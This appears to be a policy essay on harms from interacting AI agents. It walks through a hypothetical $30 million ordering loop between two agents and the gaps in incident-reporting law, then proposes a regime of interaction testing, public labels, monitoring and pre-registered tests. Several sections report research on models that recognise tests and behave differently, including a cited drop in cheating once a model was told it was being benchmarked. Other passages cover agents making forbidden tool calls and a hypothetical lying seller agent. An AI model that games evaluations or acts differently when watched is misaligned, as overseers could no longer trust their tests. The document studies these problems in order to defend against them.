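Suppose a manufacturer's agent orders a custom part from a supplier's agent, and the two agents run on frontier models from different developers. The buyer's agent has instructions to avoid shortages, so it raises its order by 20% whenever the quoted delivery time gets longer. The seller's agent has instructions to promise only what the factory can deliver, so whenever the order grows, it quotes a longer time and buys materials for the larger order.

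A manufacturer's AI agent starts with a $500,000 order for parts from a supplier's agent. After 24 rounds of messages over a weekend, the order has grown to about $40 million. By Monday, the manufacturer has ordered far more parts than it can use, the supplier has bought materials that nobody else wants, and together they lose $30 million. Neither agent has lied, broken a law or exceeded its permissions. In a test against a seller with a fixed delivery time, the manufacturer's agent would have left its order unchanged.

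Nobody has to report this under California's law, or under New York's once it takes effect. The loss is far below $1 billion, and neither agent did any of the things on the list. The order would pass $1 billion after 42 rounds, but even losing all of that money would not have to be reported, because it would involve no weapon, cyberattack, crime or escape from control.

Now suppose the seller's agent lied about delivery times to get larger orders, which could amount to theft by false pretence.

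| Loss | Seller's agent | Duty to report in California or New York? |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | told the truth | no, because the loss is too small and there was no listed conduct |
| $30 million | lied | no, because the loss is too small |
| over $1 billion | told the truth | no, because there was no listed conduct |
| over $1 billion | lied | probably, if nobody was overseeing the agent and the risk was foreseeable |

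In the last case, the developer of the seller's model most clearly has a duty to report. The developer of the buyer's model might have one too. Under the definition, a developer's model must have materially contributed to the loss, but the listed conduct can be that of "a frontier model", which need not be the developer's own. The buyer's model contributed by repeatedly raising the order.

Each developer would have arguments against reporting. Both laws exclude harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute, so each developer could argue that the other's agent was the real cause. New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. And because a catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable, a developer that had never tested its model with the other developer's could argue that it could not have foreseen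 the loss. Careful joint testing would weaken that defence, which gives developers a reason to avoid such testing.

The European rules come closest to covering the original $30 million loss. They apply to indirect harm, even if neither agent broke a rule. If the trade took place in Europe and both models were on the market there, each developer might have to report within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. It is unclear whether a bad purchase counts as "serious harm to property". Wasted materials are more likely to count than money spent on unwanted parts, and the answer could differ for the buyer and the seller.

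Even then, both developers may remain unaware of the loss. The manufacturer and the supplier know about it first, but as ordinary users they have no duty to report it under any of the provisions described here. California and New York let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the $30 million loss isn't one, and the states don't have to review the public's reports. Unless the companies pool their records, each developer may see only its own model responding sensibly to changing orders or delivery times.

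## What an interaction-testing and disclosure regime for AI agents would need

No developer or government appears to have built a complete regime for testing how AI agents interact and publishing the results, though researchers have tried many of the parts separately. The proposal below combines these parts. It is an argument from the cases in medicine, aviation and software, and its worked examples use invented numbers except where a source is cited.

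### Six assumptions that AI agents strain

Drug screening, drug monitoring and software testing each rely on assumptions that are reasonable in their own fields, but most of these assumptions hold only partly for AI agents, and some don't hold at all.

| Assumption | Who relies on it | Does it hold for AI agents? | What a regime needs instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product stays the same after testing | drug companies | rarely | results tied to exact versions, with triggers for retesting |
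| A few shared mechanisms explain most interactions | drug companies | partly, but nobody can yet calculate a pair's behaviour from them | a varied set of counterparties, and checks on how well it predicts other pairs |
| Failures need few factors | software testers | unknown | many different settings, and some large groups |
| The same test gives the same result | software testers | no | repeated runs, and rates instead of passes |
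| Someone can count the users of a combination | drug regulators | only if agents identify their models | a record of both models in each transaction |
| Knowing about the test does not change the result | both | not reliably | a measurement of how much it changes |

A 1993 trial of terfenadine still applied in 1997 because the compound was the same, but an agent changes whenever its developer updates the model or its deployer edits the instructions, so its test results can go out of date. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) describes a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, because the model's provider has updated it without notice. He calls such drops a daily reality but names no company that has had one.

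The software around the model also matters, because unnoticed faults in it may make two agents built on the same model behave differently. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined ten popular open-source agents and found that, on average, the developers' own tests ran only 44% of the lines of code that depend on the model's output. Their test generator found 122 bugs, 69 of which developers have confirmed.

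Models from different developers share some weaknesses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models from different providers also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar result for 12 models that wrote programs for 224 problems. A majority vote of five programs improved reliability less than half as much as a vote of five independent programs would have.

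These similarities suggest that a few models could represent many, but *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the apparent similarity can change drastically with the definition of independence and the choice of models and questions. Testers also can't predict from similar errors what two models will do when they interact. A chemist can calculate a rise in exposure from a few laboratory measurements, but nobody has an equivalent formula for agents. The closest equivalent so far is probably a model's rate of cooperation after its partner defects.

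The rule that failures need few factors has exceptions even in ordinary software. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) studied train control software and tentatively concluded that testing every 4-way combination might not give reasonable assurance. With agents, the number of participants can also be a factor, and trials with only two agents would miss its effects. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that group size changed collective behaviour non-linearly. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compared groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the larger groups were, if anything, slightly more prone to collective misalignment than groups of 50.

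One factor can reverse the effect of another. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on four scientific tasks in 432 configurations, with five runs of each. Extra time raised the average score of agents with the largest model and lowered it for agents with the smaller ones. A tester who tried extra time with only one model could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

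In 42% of those configurations, the agent finished the task in some runs but not in others. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on programming tasks and found that an agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical rounds. The variation persisted with the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average round. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time.

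Counting use is difficult because many agents don't identify themselves. Most of the 30 widely used agents documented in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) do not, by default, tell users or third parties that they are AI. A company that doesn't know it is dealing with an agent can't record which model the agent uses.

### Models that recognise a test

The most serious objection to relying on any test before deployment may be that many models can recognise a test, and some behave differently when they do. In a drug trial, by contrast, a volunteer's liver breaks down midazolam at the same rate whether or not the volunteer knows about the trial.

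In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the US level within a few months. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied the internal activity of six models and found that all of them distinguish test prompts from real ones.

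Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that mentioned being in a test behaved much as usual. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose shifted the results substantially, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction.

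Newer models may react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. It was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in Anthropic's audit, recognising a test shaped a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

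If recognition reduced interaction harm as much as it reduced Fable 5.2's cheating, the real rate would be almost five times the measured one (34 ÷ 7). A test that ruled out harm in more than 1% of runs would then rule out only rates above about 5% in real use. More runs wouldn't correct this, because every run would have the same bias.

In a joint test, how strongly an agent suspects that it is being tested may also depend on its counterparty. Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's records of real use, and all six judged those from Claude Opus 4.5 to be the least like a test. A tester who swapped one counterparty for another could therefore mistake a change in suspicion for an interaction between the two models. This is a conjecture, but testers could check it by showing each finished conversation to a fresh copy of the model and asking whether it came from a test.

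A regime can't prevent agents from recognising a test, but it can require testers to measure the effect of that recognition. Testers could tell the agents about the test in a random half of the runs and publish the rates for both halves. If the rates differ greatly, the verdict should be "inconclusive", which Bhardwaj recommends as a third possible result besides pass and fail. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Similar rates wouldn't prove that recognition has no effect, since agents may suspect a test without being told.

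More realistic tests would help too. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes replaying real conversations, with identifying details removed, to see how a new model behaves. A joint test could replay the start of a real negotiation, then let two live agents continue it. But OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally can't see these private conversations, so the developer might have to supply the opening messages, with an independent tester choosing among them.

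### A test plan for eight models

Suppose eight models are in common use, and a tester wants to find harmful pairs. The tester varies six factors.

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| First agent's model | the eight models | 8 |
| Second agent's model | the same eight | 8 |
| Channel | private messages, public board, shared files, no direct contact | 4 |
| Relation of goals | shared, partly opposed, fully opposed | 3 |
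| Tools | read only, change files, spend money | 3 |
| Supervision | a person approves major actions, or nobody does | 2 |

These make 8 × 8 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 4,608 combinations. A covering array can cover every pair of values in 8 × 8 = 64 tests and every triple in 8 × 8 × 4 = 256, the fewest possible in each case.

Each test needs many runs. If two agents cause harm in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no harm in 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 harmless runs rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence.

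| Plan | Tests | Total runs at 300 per test | Settings tried for each pair of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| every pair of values | 64 | 19,200 | 1 of 72 |
| every triple | 256 | 76,800 | 4 of 72 |
| every combination | 4,608 | 1,382,400 | 72 of 72 |

The last column shows the weakness of the plan with the fewest tests. Its 64 tests try each pair of models only once, although the other four factors can be combined in 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 ways. A buyer running on model 3 might meet a seller running on model 5 only on a public board, with shared goals and a person approving everything. If these two models cause harm only when they have private messages and fully opposed goals, the plan has a 1 in 12 chance of testing them under those conditions, and the tester could truthfully report full pairwise coverage even if the plan missed them.

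Testing agents takes hundreds of runs anyway, and those runs don't all have to use the same setting. The tester could instead run each of the 4,608 combinations four times, for a total of 18,432 runs, slightly fewer than the 64-test plan needs.

Suppose the harm occurs only with those two models in those roles, private messages and fully opposed goals, and then in 5% of runs. Six combinations meet these conditions (three sets of tools, with or without supervision), for a total of 24 runs. The chance of seeing the harm at least once in those runs is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. The 64-test plan would find it about 8% of the time, and the 256-test plan about 33%, with four times as many runs.

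Spreading the runs this widely leaves only four per combination, too few to learn much about any one of them. A pair that causes harm in 5% of runs in a particular setting would pass four runs there 81% of the time. The wide plan can show that a pair's average rate over all 72 settings is below about 1%. It makes sense to search widely first, then do several hundred runs on each suspicious combination and on the settings where harm would matter most. To find out whether the harm comes from the interaction, the tester also needs runs with reference agents, as in the earlier hypothetical sale.

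Wide searches of this kind are practical. Wiedmann and colleagues ran 8,640 trials in their main experiments, and five trials per configuration on each task were enough to show which factors mattered and how they affected one another. But they were comparing average scores, which takes far fewer runs than finding a rare harm. The six-factor plan also covers only two agents at a time, so a tester should add some trials with groups of perhaps 20 and 200.

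### Choosing counterparties and pairs

A new model needs to be tested against a standard set of counterparties, so that deployers can compare results across models. No single model can represent the others the way an index drug can represent other drugs. The set should include recent models from several developers, a copy of the new model, and agents instructed to lie, refuse every compromise or exploit a cooperative partner.

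Nearly all of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so these three model families would cover much of the market. Open models also belong in the set because anyone can keep an exact copy of one, whereas a developer can change or retire a model that runs only on its own servers. Results against an unchanged copy would remain comparable for years.

Testers should also check whether results from the chosen set of counterparties predict what happens in other pairs. They could predict the outcomes for some of those pairs, then test those pairs and publish the prediction errors. The ratings from He and colleagues predicted who would win games quite well, but nobody has shown that results from a small set of counterparties can predict rare harms.

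The tester can use data on how often each model is used to choose which pairs to test. Suppose the eight models have 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 5%, 2%, 2% and 1% of the market, and agents meet at random. The four most popular models account for 90% of agents, so 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of meetings are between two of those four. These meetings involve only 16 of the 64 pairs, counting each order separately, so the tester could use most of the runs on them.

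Real agents don't meet at random, and a pair that rarely meets may still handle hospital appointments or large payments. The tester should therefore reserve some runs, perhaps a fifth, for high-stakes uses and for rare pairs chosen at random. Developers could not prepare for the randomly chosen pairs, so those results would be harder to game.

### When to test again

When an agent changes, the size of the retest should depend on what changed. A fixed annual test would miss most changes, and a full test after every change would be wasteful.

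| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| new version of the model | repeat the wide search for pairs that include it |
| change to tools, permissions or how agents hand over work | check the permissions, then repeat the affected settings |
| another model reaches, say, 5% of the market | add it to the set of counterparties and test against it |
| incident reports suggest a harmful pair | recreate the reported situation within a fixed time |
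| routine check finds unexplained changes | find the cause, then repeat the affected tests |
| one year without a retest | repeat a random sample |

In the eight-model plan, a new version of one model affects 15 of the 64 ordered pairs. Repeating the wide search for those 15 pairs takes 15 × 72 × 4 = 4,320 runs, less than a quarter of the original number.

A change to permissions can be dangerous even if the agent still completes its usual tasks. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, generate a test for each tool an agent may use, each tool it may not use, and each path by which agents hand work to one another. Across ten systems, they got agents to make a forbidden call in 23 of 248 cases. They warn that covering all of these does not prove a system safe, but it is a quick check to run before a more demanding joint test.

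Developers should give every version its own identifier, so that deployers know when a model changes. Routine checks can catch unannounced changes. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs of a task. In his experiments, stopping as soon as the evidence was clear reduced the number of runs by 78%. With that reduction, a deployer would need about 22 runs per task, few enough to repeat every week.

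### Who runs the tests, and how to contain them

Three types of organisation could share the testing. Developers could run the standard set before release. An independent tester could repeat a sample of those results and pair unreleased models from different developers. Marketplaces could test the finished agents, including the deployers' tools and instructions, before admitting them.

The marketplace part largely follows Reid and colleagues, whose shared test environment would also give the results to all participants.

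The independent tester needs API access to a version of each model that stays fixed throughout the test, enough capacity for tens of thousands of runs, and permission to keep the messages until others have checked the results. It doesn't need the models' internal parameters. The tester should do some runs with the product's normal safeguards on, so deployers learn how the product behaves, and some with them off, so developers learn how the model itself behaves. The contract should forbid the tester to train models on the outputs, which would address the worry about distillation, and forbid developers to cut off access because they dislike a result.

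Lu (2026) warns in *Safe AI Evaluation* that systems can cause harm during evaluation, including to organisations that do not train, test or host the model. The break-in at Hugging Face and the AISI incident are examples. Lu adds that testers must control the agents that help run a test as well as the agents under test.

A joint test should therefore use simulated shops, invented money and copies of websites, with no route to the internet. The agents should share no storage beyond the channels the test plan allows. Someone outside the test should be able to stop every agent at once. These precautions make the test less realistic and perhaps easier for the agents to recognise as a test, which is another reason to measure whether they do.

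### The interaction label

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries, and only four of the 30 agents came with safety tests of the agent itself. A short public label could provide some of this missing information. The table shows a label for buyer B from the earlier hypothetical sale.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Main warning | a person should approve any purchase above $1,000 from seller A |
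| Agent | versions of the model and software, its tools, and a $10,000 spending limit |
| Harm counted | paying for goods that the seller misdescribed |
| Counterparties | names and versions of all models and scripted agents |
| Settings | all 72, and how many runs each received |
| Worst result | 20 harmful runs per 1,000 with seller A |
| Comparison | 2 with both reference agents, 6 with seller A alone, 8 with buyer B alone, so 12 expected if risks add |
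| Uncertainty | 10,000 runs for each of the four rates; the excess of 8 has a standard error of about 2 |
| Test recognition | 19 harmful runs per 1,000 when the agents knew about the test, 21 when nobody told them |
| Not tested | groups of more than two agents |
| Tester and date | who ran the test, who paid, and what would trigger a retest |

The warning comes first so that readers don't have to search for it, as doctors had to with mibefradil's label. It should also describe the dangerous behaviour, such as accepting unverified claims about goods, so that a deployer could recognise the same risk with an untested seller.

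The overall verdict should be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on, a rule that *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes for tests in controlled environments. For example, 10,000 runs against an unrealistic seller would support a precise claim about trade with that seller but only a weak one about real trade. A label that gave only the number of runs would hide that weakness.

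A label may damage a rival's business by naming its model as a dangerous counterparty. The rival should see the evidence before publication and have a short time, perhaps 30 days, to reply or fix the problem, but it should not be able to block the label. If deployers face immediate danger, the tester should warn them at once.

Some information should go only to a regulator or another trusted body. This includes the full messages, the agents' private instructions and price limits, results for unreleased models, and details that would help someone cause the harm deliberately. Each company's count of how often particular models interact may also need protection, because it reveals market share. The public label should list how many results the tester withheld and why, so that no one can use confidentiality to hide bad results.

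### Monitoring after release

Even the best-designed tests will miss some harms. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017) found that about 70% of the software failures it analysed would have been hard to reveal through in-house testing. The vast majority of the underlying faults appeared only when the program interacted with its environment, such as the operating system. The study covered conventional programs, but an AI agent's environment can include other companies' agents, which are even less predictable.

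The most useful first step would be for agents to exchange a model identifier and a shared transaction number when they interact. Deployers would record both. If a sale went wrong, investigators could match the two sides' records without searching everyone's messages. Companies could also count how often each pair of models interacted.

Reid and colleagues recommend shared incident reporting and monitoring of the whole population of agents, because each company sees only its own part of a wider pattern. A trusted body could query company records as Sentinel queries medical records, then compare the number of incidents involving each pair of models with the number expected from the two models separately. The reporting threshold should be far below a billion dollars, and deployers should report too.

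After a signal, testers should promptly run an experiment and publish the results, which did not happen after the reports on cerivastatin. Testers of AI agents have an advantage over drug companies because they can repeat a suspicious encounter thousands of times in a contained environment without endangering anyone. A regime could require a first result within, say, 30 days of a signal.

New incidents can also improve the tests. OpenAI built tests from failures it had observed in a model that worked for long periods without supervision. It says improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in later use. In the same way, an incident between two companies' agents could become a standard test for other companies' agents.

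### Preventing selective reporting

A company can mislead without inventing data by publishing only its best test results. Suppose its agent causes harm in 1% of runs with a certain counterparty. A set of 300 runs has about a 5% chance of showing no harm. If the company runs 20 such sets, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one set with no harm to report.

Choosing the comparison after seeing the results has the same effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against picking the best run this way, and describes a comparison where one configuration led another by 0.054 points on a group of tasks, with a single task contributing an advantage of 0.300. A company that chooses its own tasks could create or erase such a lead.

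Developers should register a test plan with an outside body before the first run. The plan should include the counterparties, the definition of harm, the number of runs and the stopping rule. Every run should get a number when it begins, and the final report should account for all of them, including crashes and runs the tester excluded. The outside body can then repeat a random sample of runs and read some of the messages itself to check any automatic judge.

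Registration does not stop a developer from running private tests first, finding its model's worst counterparties, and leaving them out of the plan it registers. The common set of counterparties and the pairs drawn by lot limit this, because the developer chooses neither. Companies that promptly file bad results should also have some protection from penalties for filing them, as airlines do in ASIAS.

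### Cost, staleness and smaller companies

Published costs of agent runs vary widely. Wiedmann and colleagues report averages of $0.11 to $0.42 per run, depending on the task. Bhardwaj estimates $5 to $15 for a complex run on a frontier model, although his own 7,605 trials cost only $227, or about three cents each. A run with two interacting agents would cost roughly twice as much as a run with one.

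| Plan | Runs | Cost of simple tasks | Cost of complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| four runs of every combination | 18,432 | $4,000–$15,000 | $184,000–$553,000 |
| every triple, 300 runs each | 76,800 | $17,000–$65,000 | $768,000–$2.3 million |
| every combination, 300 runs each | 1,382,400 | $300,000–$1.2 million | $14 million–$41 million |

The wide search is cheap for a large developer even at the higher prices, and each result is useful to the developers of both models. These figures exclude staff, the test environment and people to check the results, which could cost more than the runs. Stopping early saves money when a pair is clearly dangerous, but it still takes about 300 runs to show that a safe pair's rate of harmful interactions is not above 1%.

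The objection that results will soon be out of date is partly right. If each of the eight models were updated six times a year, they would need 48 retests, or about 207,000 runs. For complex tasks, these would cost $2.1 million to $6.2 million a year, which several large developers could afford if they shared the cost. Time is a harder constraint, because a developer that plans to release a model within days may not wait for the results. A regime could let the developer release the model labelled "not yet tested with other agents" and let deployers decide whether to use it for payments or medical bookings. Old results would still be useful for comparison, since a sudden change between versions is a reason to look more closely.

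Smaller companies would find the costs harder to bear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a principle of proportionality, under which evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without overburdening providers. For example, a start-up whose agent only collects price quotes might run a few hundred free tests against a public set of counterparties. A company whose agents make millions of payments would have to do much more, whatever its size. A small deployer could rely on the label of the model it uses and test only its own tools and instructions.

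Large developers would still have two advantages. Their models would probably make up most of the standard set, so everyone else would test compatibility with those models at no cost to the large developers. Deployers might also avoid a small developer's model because few others had tested their agents with it. Public funding for tests of less common models would reduce these advantages, as would a rule that developers in the standard set must give all qualified testers access on the same terms. Neither measure would eliminate them, so the companies whose models are in the standard set should not control the body that chooses it.
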